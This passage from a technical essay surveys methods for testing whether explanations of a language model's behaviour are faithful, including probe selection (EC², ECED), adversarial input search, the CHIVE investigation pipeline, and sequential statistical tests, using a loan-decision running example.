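times as much as the best possible strategy, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely rule. With p_min = 0.1, the factor is 5.6. The proof relies on a general theorem from *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), by Golovin and Krause, and that theorem turned out to have a flawed proof. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, describe the error and construct a problem on which greedy selection costs at least 1.3 times the optimum, although the theorem implies that it should be optimal. Their counterexample isn't a problem of sorting rules into classes, so the original bound for EC² could still be true, but it has lost its proof.

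Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) prove a weaker bound in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*. Greedy selection costs at most 4 × (1 + ln(Q/η)) times the optimum, where Q is the total edge weight and η is the smallest weight of any edge. EC² appears to meet their conditions. In the first example, Q/η is 0.24/0.04 = 6, which gives a factor of about 11, but EC² needs only one probe, the best possible. The bound is mainly reassurance that costs can't grow out of control on a long list of rules, as they can with greedy information gain.

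The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is on the list, that the prior probabilities are right, that each rule gives a definite answer to every probe, and that the pool can settle the verdict.

A tester who does want the exact rule can use simpler methods. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, choose the test expected to eliminate the most hypotheses per unit of cost. They prove that, with m hypotheses, this costs at most 8 × (1 + ln m) times the optimum. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, selects groups of tests instead and keeps the average cost below 7.3 log₂ m times the optimum. For 31 rules, both bounds are about 36 times the optimum. The usual cost can be far below such bounds. Al-Thani and colleagues report that greedy selection performed very well on the real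 identification problems they tried.

### An experiment on theories of human choice

Golovin and colleagues tested their approach by using it to find which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. The theories were expected value, prospect theory, constant relative risk aversion, and a theory based on the mean, spread and skew of the payoffs. Each test offered a choice between two lotteries with possible payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10. Three of the theories have adjustable settings, so each of those covers many exact rules, much like an explanation that gives no cut-off.

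EffECXtive is a fast approximation of EC². In 1,000 simulated cases with fixed settings, it identified the right theory significantly more accurately than information gain, which beat choosing tests at random. Three other methods did worse than random, including one that always picked the test with the least predictable answer. When the settings were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive.

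That second result is a reason for caution about the fast version, EffECXtive. It uses only the current class probabilities, and Golovin and colleagues' own proof of failure applies to every method that does so. In the example about sex, EffECXtive would score both applications at zero. Full EC² takes little computation for a few dozen rules, so testers have no reason to give up its advantage.

The researchers also gave 11 people 30 tests each. Expected value best described seven of them, prospect theory two, and the remaining theories one each. Nobody knew which theory these people followed, so this experiment shows that the method can run in real time but not that its classifications were right.

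### Noisy answers

EC² eliminates a rule after one contradictory answer, which is too harsh if the model follows its rule in only 90% of runs. To allow for this, Golovin and colleagues make a copy of each rule for every possible pattern of wrong answers and put all of a rule's copies in the same class. For a pool of ten answers, each rule needs ten copies if exactly one answer will be wrong, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if any number could be.

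Keeping just one copy of each rule, and multiplying its probability by the chance of the observed answer, can lead the tester to prefer an uninformative test to an informative one. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) give an example in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*. Three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two belong to the same class. A test no better than a coin toss halves all three probabilities whatever the answer, which removes 0.18 of the 0.24 edge weight. A noiseless test that separates the first hypothesis from the others removes only 0.112 on average.

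Their algorithm, ECED, corrects for this. For each rule and answer, let λ be the probability of that answer under the rule, divided by the probability of the rule's most likely answer. A rule that expected the answer has λ = 1, and with 10% noise a rule that expected the opposite has λ = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The score of a probe is

average over answers of the sum, over edges, of weight × (m² − λ₁λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ belong to the rules at the two ends, and m is the largest λ of any rule for that answer. For a coin toss every λ is 1, so the score is zero. On the loan probes of the previous section, with 10% noise, ECED gives 0.22 to raising the income and removing the note together, 0.18 to lowering the debt or removing the note, and 0.11 to raising the income. That is the same order as for information about the verdict.

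The method also allows for correlated answers, which are normal when only the verdict matters. If a tester knows only that an explanation is unfaithful, one answer that fits the income rule makes another such answer more likely.

ECED also has a guarantee, though a looser one, for yes-or-no tests that each have the same noise rate under every rule. Its bound on the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate of the noisiest test. Raising ε from 10% to 40% multiplies that factor by 16. ECED did about as well as the simpler method that can prefer coin tosses in a rerun of the economics problem with six theories, and much better on a task of learning preferences from paired comparisons.

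ECED is designed for persistent noise, where repeating a test gives the same wrong answer. Repeated runs average out much of a language model's randomness. But if the model reacts oddly to one phrase in the application, it may do so every time, and only a differently worded probe will reveal the problem.

### Partly faithful explanations

Many explanations are only partly faithful. If "partly faithful" is a third verdict with its own set of rules, EC² works as before, with three classes. The problem is harder when the auditor must accept or reject but would be content with either verdict on a borderline rule.

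In the earlier loan example, the explanation is "debt is above 40% of income", and we assume here that the eight kinds of application matter equally. The auditor will accept the explanation if it predicts more than 75% of the model's answers and reject it if it predicts less than 75%. At exactly 75%, either verdict is acceptable.

| The model declines if | Explanation is right on | Suitable verdict |
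|---|---|---|
| Debt is high | 8 of 8 | accept |
| Debt is high, and income is low or the note is bad | 7 of 8 | accept |
| Debt is high and the note is bad | 6 of 8 | either |
| Debt is high or the note is bad | 6 of 8 | either |
| Income is low | 4 of 8 | reject |
| The note is bad | 4 of 8 | reject |

If answers aren't noisy, lowering the debt is now enough to decide the verdict. If the model approves, the first three rules remain, and "accept" is the right verdict for all of them. If it declines, the last three remain, and "reject" is right for all of those. An auditor who required an exact match would need more probes after an approval.

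Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, extended EC² to overlapping classes like these. Their method, Hyperedge Cutting, replaces edges between two rules with links among larger groups that no single verdict suits. With two overlapping verdicts, the weight still to be cut comes to

(probability of rules that suit only "accept") × (probability of rules that suit only "reject") × (probability of all rules still possible)

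again using the original probabilities. The product reaches zero once one verdict suits every remaining rule. Javdani and colleagues' guarantee relies on the same flawed theorem as EC²'s, but *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) gives a different algorithm with its own proof. Its cost is at most on the order of r log m times the optimum, where r is the largest number of verdicts that suit any one rule.

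A percentage is a crude tolerance. An explanation could predict seven of eight answers and still omit that the model turns down women in the eighth case. An auditor who cares about that should classify every rule that uses the applicant's sex as "reject", even if sex rarely changes the answer.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Wrongly accepting an explanation may leave discrimination in place, while wrongly rejecting one may cost only a further investigation. If wrongly accepting costs C_A and wrongly rejecting costs C_R, the auditor loses less on average by accepting only when

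probability that the explanation is faithful > C_A ÷ (C_A + C_R)

With costs of 4 and 1, the threshold is 80%.

An auditor who chooses one probe at a time by its value of information, meaning how much it reduces the expected loss, can miss probes that are useful only in combination. In the loan example with 10% noise, the stated rule starts at a probability of 50%, so the auditor would reject it, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the auditor lowers the debt and the model approves, the probability rises to 71%, which is still too low to accept. The auditor will reject the explanation whatever the answer, so the probe has no value by this measure. Removing the note has none either, for the same reason. But if both answers favour the explanation, its probability reaches 93%, which is high enough to accept, and running the pair cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.22. Value of information was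 also one of the methods that did worse than random in Golovin and colleagues' simulations.

EC² can account for unequal losses from mistakes through the definition of its classes. The tester lists the possible patterns of answers to the whole pool, works out which verdict would have the lower expected loss after each pattern, and puts patterns with the same verdict in the same class. If the pool contains just those two loan probes, only one of the four patterns leads to "accept". The total edge weight is 0.25, and lowering the debt is expected to cut 0.19 of it, so the probe counts as useful under EC². If the probes can settle the verdict with certainty, the losses from mistakes don't affect the classes.

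*Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) combines error costs with overlapping classes. A verdict is acceptable if its expected value is within a chosen margin of that of the best verdict available after running every probe. The paper's method, DiRECt, builds a separate EC² problem for each verdict and stops when it has solved any one of them. It was often orders of magnitude faster than Hyperedge Cutting, with similar results. The speed matters when there are many possible verdicts. With only "accept" and "reject", either method is easy to compute, and the auditor's main difficulty is deciding how to weigh wrongly accepting an explanation against wrongly rejecting one.

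## Searching for inputs on which the explanation fails

Ranking only works on existing probes, whereas a search generates new ones based on the model's answers to earlier probes.

For an application x, let q(x) be the chance of "decline" that the explanation implies, and r(x) the share of runs in which the model does decline. The search looks for

the valid x with the largest |q(x) − r(x)|

An application is valid if the edit changes what it is supposed to change, the case is possible, and the explanation covers it. Requiring validity matters more in a search than in a fixed pool, because absurd or contradictory applications often produce large gaps and a careless search will keep selecting them.

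Nobody knows r(x) until they run the probe, so searching usually takes more runs than ranking, but it can find failures that none of the listed rules predict. Expected information gain can't identify those failures, because it is zero wherever the listed rules agree.

### Inputs on which two accounts disagree

The search takes fewer runs of the model if the tester compares the explanation with one rival explanation. The tester can calculate what each predicts without running the model, and then run the model only on the probes where the predictions differ.

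Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used this idea in *Controversial stimuli* to find out which neural networks recognise handwritten digits most like people do. The networks nearly all agree on ordinary digits, so the researchers generated images on which two networks disagreed and asked people what they saw. A person's answer can't match both networks, so it is always evidence against at least one of them.

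Suppose the aim is an image that network A reads as a 7 and network B reads as a 3. In its simplest form, the score is

controversiality = the smaller of (A's probability of a 7) and (B's probability of a 3)

The program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score, which is the smaller of the two networks' probabilities. The researchers kept images that reached 0.75, which means both probabilities had to reach that level.

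In the loan example, A is the explanation (rule F, decline for high debt), B is a rival rule, and the digits become "decline" and "approve". With 10% noise, a probe that both raises the income and removes the note scores 0.9 against the income rule, the note rule, and the combined rule, which requires both high debt and a bad note. Lowering the debt also scores 0.9 against the income and note rules, but only 0.1 against the combined rule, because that rule and F then predict the same answer.

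Golan and colleagues say the expected reduction in entropy would be the ideal score but is hard to calculate for images without strong assumptions. Their substitute can rank weak probes in the wrong order. A probe for which two rules predict "decline" with probabilities of 60% and 50% scores 0.5, while one with probabilities of 100% and 90% scores 0.1, although the second is about seven times as informative. The cut-off removes most of this problem, because any probe that scores at least 0.75 is expected to give at least 0.19 bits about which of two equally likely rules is right.

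Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. When the search pitted two networks of the usual kind against each other, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both networks. A network that models what each digit looks like matched human judgement best, but on the ordinary digits alone it did worse than several of the others. A search can therefore reverse a ranking based on typical inputs.

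For text, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) finds pairs of sentences on which two language models disagree about which is more likely, either by selecting them from a large collection or by altering natural sentences step by step. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) computes every classifier's prediction on a huge set of unlabelled images and selects the images on which the classifiers disagree most. That method suits explanations written as code, because a program can apply F and a rival to a million invented applications before the tester runs the model even once.

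The "MAD" in that title stands for "maximum discrepancy". An older method, maximum differentiation, inspired this one. Testers can apply the older method to explanations without a list of rivals. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compared two formulas for measuring picture quality. Starting from a distorted photograph, a program held one formula's score constant while pushing the other's as high and then as low as it would go. Viewers compared the two resulting pictures. If one clearly looked worse, the formula whose score was held constant was at fault, because it had rated them equal.

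The tester holds constant every fact the explanation mentions and changes the others to move the model's answer as far as possible. In the loan example, the tester keeps debt at 45% of income and writes the most and least attractive applications that this allows. F predicts "decline" for both. The tester then does the same with debt at 35%, where F predicts "approve" for both. The second pair is needed to catch a rule that declines for high debt *or* a bad note.

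Wang and Simoncelli warn that their search can get stuck before it reaches the most extreme pictures. Failing to find a visible difference may therefore be weak evidence, but this limitation doesn't weaken the evidence from any difference the search does find. They also note that disproving one formula doesn't validate the other.

### A search loop for text

The image searches calculate how each small change to a pixel affects the score. Text changes in jumps, and testers often see only the model's answers, so someone has to propose the edits. A language model can do this in a loop:

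1. **Propose.** Show a language model the original input, the explanation and all results so far. Ask for several edits on which the explanation makes a clear prediction that might be wrong.
2. **Filter.** Discard edits that are impossible, contradictory or outside the explanation's range. Write down the explanation's prediction for each of the rest.
3. **Run.** Run each remaining edit a few times, in a new conversation each time, and calculate the gap between prediction and result.
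4. **Revise.** Write a rule that would account for the largest gaps, and propose edits that would separate it from the explanation. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the model declines when high debt comes with either a low income or a bad note. In the first round, lowering the debt, raising the income and removing the note each give the answer that F predicts. In the second round, the tester changes two facts at once, and the model approves the application with a higher income and no note, although F predicts "decline". In the third round, the tester starts from that approved application and restores only the low income, then only the note. The model declines both times, so either fact is enough when the debt is high.

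The first round gave no hint of where to look, but if the model's answers vary from run to run, changes in how often it gives each answer may provide one. For example, removing the note alone might cut refusals from 97% to 85%. That wouldn't flip the model's usual answer, but it would suggest testing the note's removal together with other changes. The loop should therefore record rates as well as flipped answers.

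Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) ran an early automated search of this kind in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. They tested a small network that judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained its judgement. Their program took an explanation, such as "Snowboarding is done outside", and produced statements that contradict it. A second network, trained to generate inputs from explanations, then wrote a new input that might lead the first network to give one of those statements as its explanation. In this example, the first network explained its new answer with "Snowboarding is not done outside."

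The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items. The researchers checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new inputs realistic, which suggests about 443 usable pairs. They also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none, so the failure of a manual search was poor evidence that the network was consistent.

A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a network that detects a dog in a picture when answering one question but fails to detect it when answering another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" could both be faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Comparing the answer an explanation predicts with the model's actual answer avoids this ambiguity if the prediction depends only on facts in the input.

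### CHIVE

CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built, is the most thorough automated search for the causes of model behaviour so far. It starts from a surprising behaviour and looks for an explanation, whereas a tester usually starts with an explanation. The experiments are the same in both cases. CHIVE has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
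2. **Screen.** An investigator model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and compares the behaviour rate with the original.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Only investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10 enter the evaluation data.

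A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer. Nobody may change the question once the experiments begin, so an investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its theory. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

In the randomNum case described earlier, renaming the two parameters nearly stopped Gemma 3 27B from misstating the function's range.

| Change to the prompt | Wrong range |
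|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added saying what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Both renamed to "a" and "b" | 3% |

The surrounding code evidently didn't cause the mistake. Renaming either parameter alone nearly removes it, so the mistake depends mostly on the two names appearing together. The interaction, calculated as for the loan, is 0.87 − 0.17 − 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.66. It would be 1 if the model always made the mistake with both names and never otherwise. "Upper" and "lower" also cause many errors, so the cause is names that suggest limits rather than the words "max" and "min" themselves.

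The investigator's report also lists as refuted the theory that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug to seem helpful. But asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the error rate, so reluctance to criticise, or inattention, may account for part of the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues expect errors like this and rely on the measured results rather than treating the investigator's explanations as ground truth.

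Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims that a certain edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moves the rate by at most 15. Claims in between are left out, such as the one about the bug-hunting request, where the rate dropped by 44 points.

Three filters then remove claims with a vague mechanism, claims that don't replicate when an agent redoes the edit from a description, and claims whose edit changed several things at once. The second and third filters each keep about 90% of the claims. For Gemma 3 27B, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims. The remaining claims therefore tend to involve behaviours with a single clear cause, which are the easiest to explain.

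CHIVE can also produce evidence against a model's own explanation of its behavior. Given a list of 14 television shows, Qwen3-8B had to choose two and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and said in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs, even though the show's popularity had not changed.

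### Guessing causes and choosing between them

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, and could call one of the tools up to five times before estimating the probability that the claim was true. The table shows the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, where guessing would score 0.5.

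| Evidence available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them causally. The natural-language autoencoder did so for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined.

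In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied it from the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

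The predictors could read activations but not change them, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that people mostly use these tools where no simple experiment is available. They still conclude that causal claims based on such readings are only suggestive. The result is a good reason for anyone who can run the model on edited prompts to do so instead of relying on activation readings.

The models' own explanations did no better. When Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model explained behaviours that CHIVE had found, none of five predictors benefited. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations do help, but they tested two-way decisions about short, structured cases, while the behaviours CHIVE found were often mistakes or odd choices in long conversations.

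Plausible causes seem easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five hypotheses, ten times for each case. The published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts in every case, and usually in all 10. There were only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which could have made guessing easier. But if the result holds more widely, researchers should put little effort into brainstorming and most of it into experiments that distinguish between the hypotheses.

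### Agents that test explanations claim by claim

An agent can also test an explanation before anyone relies on it. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built an agent that splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones with up to three calls each. It marks each tested claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive, then rewrites the explanation accordingly.

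The researchers tested this method on programs that play Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources. If a draft explanation is that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the agent testing the explanation can remove the iron from the scene and see whether the program still makes the pickaxe. The researchers scored the final explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it, then running the program on edited scenes to check them.

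With testing, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best of the other methods and 18% for a version that reflected on its draft without testing anything. When the researchers scored identical drafts, testing did better than reflection in 34 of 41 scenarios. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the untested versions didn't get as many extra queries, so some of the gain could come from seeing more of the program's behaviour. An explanation that makes only a few simple claims may also face easier tests.

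Their definition of "refuted" also needs care, because the agent may reject a claim when removing the stated cause leaves the action unchanged. If either of two reasons would have led the program to make the pickaxe, removing one doesn't change the action, even though both reasons are real. A claim should fail this test only if it says the cause was necessary.

Other researchers use similar agents to test descriptions of the features inside a model. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that chooses each test based on earlier results, because scanning a large fixed collection of text is inefficient when testing only a handful of features.

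In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that are more active when a model reads step-by-step reasoning than when it reads other text, and no feature passed every test. They first inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without reasoning, which activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model and data. For the rest, they had a language model write text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature did not activate.

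Testers can challenge an explanation of an answer by searching for inputs that keep the stated cause but change the answer, or inputs that remove the stated cause but keep the answer.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent to revise feature descriptions that fail. For each description, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. One feature was first described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but after a few rounds the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

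They report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original description was ranked against up to four revised ones. With four, a random ranking would put a revised description first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence for the method than these percentages.

### False failures from selection

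Searching for failed probes can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful, because the search selects chance failures from many attempts. Suppose an explanation is faithful and the model follows the rule it describes in 90% of runs. If a tester runs 100 probes once each, about ten will contradict the explanation by chance. Someone who saw only those ten would think the explanation was unfaithful.

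The remedy is to repeat the probes. If the tester gives each probe five fresh runs and counts it as failed only when at least four contradict the explanation, the chance of a false failure on one probe is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

Across 100 probes, that leaves about 0.05 expected false failures. Repeating only the ten or so probes that failed the first time takes about 50 extra runs instead of 500. It also lowers the expected number of false failures to about 0.005, because a probe must fail in both stages to be counted. The original failure can't count as one of the five runs, since the tester chose the probe because of it.

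This rule also discards some real failures. A probe that contradicts the explanation in 90% of runs passes both stages 83% of the time, but one that contradicts it in 60% of runs passes only 20% of the time. In the earlier example, removing the officer's note cut refusals from 97% to 60%, and the rule would miss the note's influence about 97% of the time. To detect partial effects like this, testers have to compare rates over many more runs.

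Selecting the edits that fail most often also exaggerates their failure rates. If a search tries 200 edits with ten runs each, and the true failure rate is 10% for all of them, there is a 92% chance that at least one edit will fail four or more times. The tester would then report a failure rate of 40% or higher for an edit that is no worse than the others, and would need fresh runs of that edit to estimate its rate fairly.

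CHIVE's thresholds protect it fairly well against chance. If a behaviour occurs in half of all runs both before and after an edit, two batches of 30 runs will differ by 50 percentage points only about once in 7,000 comparisons. But repeating the same text can't reveal that an effect depends on one accidental phrase. CHIVE's reproducibility filter addresses this by having an agent write the edit again from a description such as "change the athlete to a musician". Testers should do the same with any failure that matters.

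Comparing two explanations by searching for inputs on which they fail is fair only if the same effort goes into searching for each. An explanation that hasn't failed after 20 attempts hasn't done better than one that first fails on the 150th.

### One counterexample or a failure rate

Whether a single confirmed failure is enough depends on what the explanation claims. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, define a claim as a set of conditions and a proposition that should hold whenever an input meets them. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions and makes the proposition false. They applied this to faulty computer programs, with a script to check that each input was allowed. (The best models they tested found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs, but those models date from early 2025 and the figure says little about current ones.)

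An explanation is tested on whether the model answers as predicted across a range of inputs that the testers agreed on beforehand. "The applicant's sex made no difference to any decision" is a claim about every case in that range. One realistic pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex refutes it if the model decides them differently and the difference persists over fresh runs. An auditor looking for discrimination doesn't need to know how often it happens.

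"Decline if debt is above 40% of income" is also a claim about every case if we read it as a complete rule. Few explanations of a language model would survive a determined search for counterexamples if we read them that strictly. Ma and colleagues call their own definition of a reasoning feature intentionally strict, and their result doesn't show that the features are useless for telling reasoning from other text on average. To judge whether an explanation is a good guide to ordinary cases, a person needs to know its failure rate on those cases.

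A search for failures can't show how often the explanation fails for real applicants. If an agent writes 40 probes to make the explanation fail and 12 of them succeed, the failure rate among real applicants could still be 1% or 30%. To estimate that rate, testers have to draw probes at random from the cases they care about. If 100 random probes produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. But if the explanation fails for one applicant in 1,000, 100 random probes have a 90% chance of missing the failure, while a good search might find it quickly. Auditors who want both to estimate the failure rate and to find rare failures should keep the two sets of probes separate.

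A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a claim holds in every case. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this point about simplified networks used as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. Researchers usually check these stand-ins on unaltered text. Replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the 20 most active features. The overlap between the old and new sets, where 1 means identical, fell to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst layer of each model tested. Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word after 21% of such replacements.

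Each attack shows that the overlap can fall at least that far, but a better attack might lower it further. Ladner and Althoff instead use formal verification to calculate a guaranteed bound that covers every combination of synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, they could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place, even after retraining the stand-in to be more stable. Their method works one layer at a time and doesn't yet scale to a whole model.

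When the range of possible inputs is small, testers can get a kind of guarantee by running all of them. The loan example has only eight kinds of application. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is affordable with a cheap model. The result holds only for the wording that the testers used.

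## How often to run a probe, when to stop and what it costs

When repeating a suspicious probe, a tester can check the answers as they arrive and stop once they settle the question. Repeating every such probe five times is simple, but five runs are more than some need and far too few for others.

### Repeating one probe

Suppose only two rules are left, the explanation (F) and one rival. By Bayes' rule, each answer from the model changes the odds on F:

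new odds = old odds × (probability of the answer under F) ÷ (probability of the answer under the rival)

If F gives a 90% chance of refusal and the rival gives 10%, each refusal multiplies the odds in favor of F by 9 and each approval divides them by 9. Two refusals take even odds to 81 to 1. A refusal and an approval cancel out, so a tester who stops when one outcome leads the other by two needs 2.4 runs on average.

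Now suppose the rival predicts "decline" 80% of the time. A refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.125, while an approval halves them. If F is true, the average gain per run in the logarithm of the odds is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.053 bits

Odds of 19 to 1 take log₂ 19 = 4.25 bits, so the tester needs about 80 runs.

| "Decline" under F | "Decline" under the rival | Runs to reach 19 to 1 if F is true | Runs if the rival is true |
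|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 80% | 80 | 66 |

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald made this calculation into a test, for quality control in factories. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios together and stops when the product rises to A or falls to B:

A = (1 − β) ÷ α and B = β ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the chance of accepting F when the rival is true, and β is the chance of rejecting F when F is true. The limit A follows because any sequence of answers that ends there is at least A times as probable under F as under the rival. The same holds for the total probability of all such sequences, so the chance of accepting F when it is true (1 − β) must be at least A times α. The same argument gives B. With both error rates at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19.

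Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) point out in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average than Wald's. To separate 90% from 80% with 5% error rates, a tester who fixes the number of runs in advance needs about 130. Wald's test averages about 70, slightly below the 80 in the table because a few sequences end early at the wrong limit.

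The test works less well when neither rule is right. If the model really declines 85% of the time, the odds have almost no tendency to move toward either rule. The test then takes about 100 runs on average, and the two verdicts are roughly equally likely. Testers should set a maximum number of runs beforehand and report "undecided" if they reach it.

### Switching between probes

When F has several rivals, the tester may need more than one kind of probe. Herman Chernoff studied this problem in 1959. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains that Wald's test repeats the same experiment, while Chernoff lets the tester choose an experiment at each step. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) adds that Chernoff divided the possible states of the world into two groups and asked only which group contains the true one. A verdict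 on an explanation has the same form, with F in one group and its rivals in the other.

Applied to probes, the Chernoff test works like this:

1. Find the rule that best fits the answers so far.
2. Assume it is true, and find the mix of probes that builds evidence fastest against whichever opposing rule is hardest to exclude.
3. Draw one probe at random from that mix, run it once and update the odds.
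4. Stop when the leading rule is far enough ahead of every opposing rule.

In step 2, the tester chooses each probe's share of the runs to maximise

the minimum, over opposing rules, of the sum, over probes, of share × KL(leading rule ‖ opposing rule)

Suppose we add R4, which declines for high debt *or* a bad note, to the three loan rivals R1 (low income), R2 (bad note) and R3 (high debt *and* a bad note). With 10% noise, a probe gives 2.54 bits per run against any rival whose prediction differs from F's. The probe that raises the income and removes the note can't separate F from R4, and the probe that lowers the debt can't separate F from R3. If F is in the lead, the best mix divides the runs equally between these two probes, which gives an average of 1.27 bits per run against R3 and R4, and 2.54 against R1 and R2. If two runs of each probe all match F's predictions, the odds favour F over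 every rival by at least 81 to 1.

If R3 is the leading rule, the only opposing rule is F, so every run should use a probe that separates the two, such as removing the note. Rejecting an explanation usually takes fewer kinds of probe than accepting it.

The Chernoff test is optimal only as the permitted error rate approaches zero. *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016) adds that the best mix of experiments can be hard to calculate when there are many hypotheses or experiments. The original proof also assumes that every experiment separates every pair of hypotheses, which isn't true of the loan probes. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes that assumption by occasionally choosing an experiment at random, regardless of which hypothesis is leading.

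Early in a test, the leading rule is often wrong. Vershinin and colleagues warn that the choice of experiments can then swing back and forth, and describe a version that explores until the probability of one hypothesis passes a set threshold above 50%. Results that hold as the error rate approaches zero give little assurance to a tester who expects to make ten or twenty runs. Recalculating the EC² score or the expected information gain after each answer is a reasonable default, and Chernoff's mix becomes more useful when the required odds are high.

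### Checking after every run

Testers often use an ordinary significance test instead, check it as results arrive and stop at the first significant result. With a 5% test and five evenly spaced checks, this raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Wald's test avoids this problem but requires an exact prediction from the rival.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a more flexible approach called testing by betting. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against a claim before each observation. If the claim is true, no bet increases this wealth on average.

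Suppose the explanation implies that the model will decline at least 90% of the time after the officer's note is removed. The tester might bet so that an approval multiplies the wealth by 4 and a refusal multiplies it by 2/3. If the model declines exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

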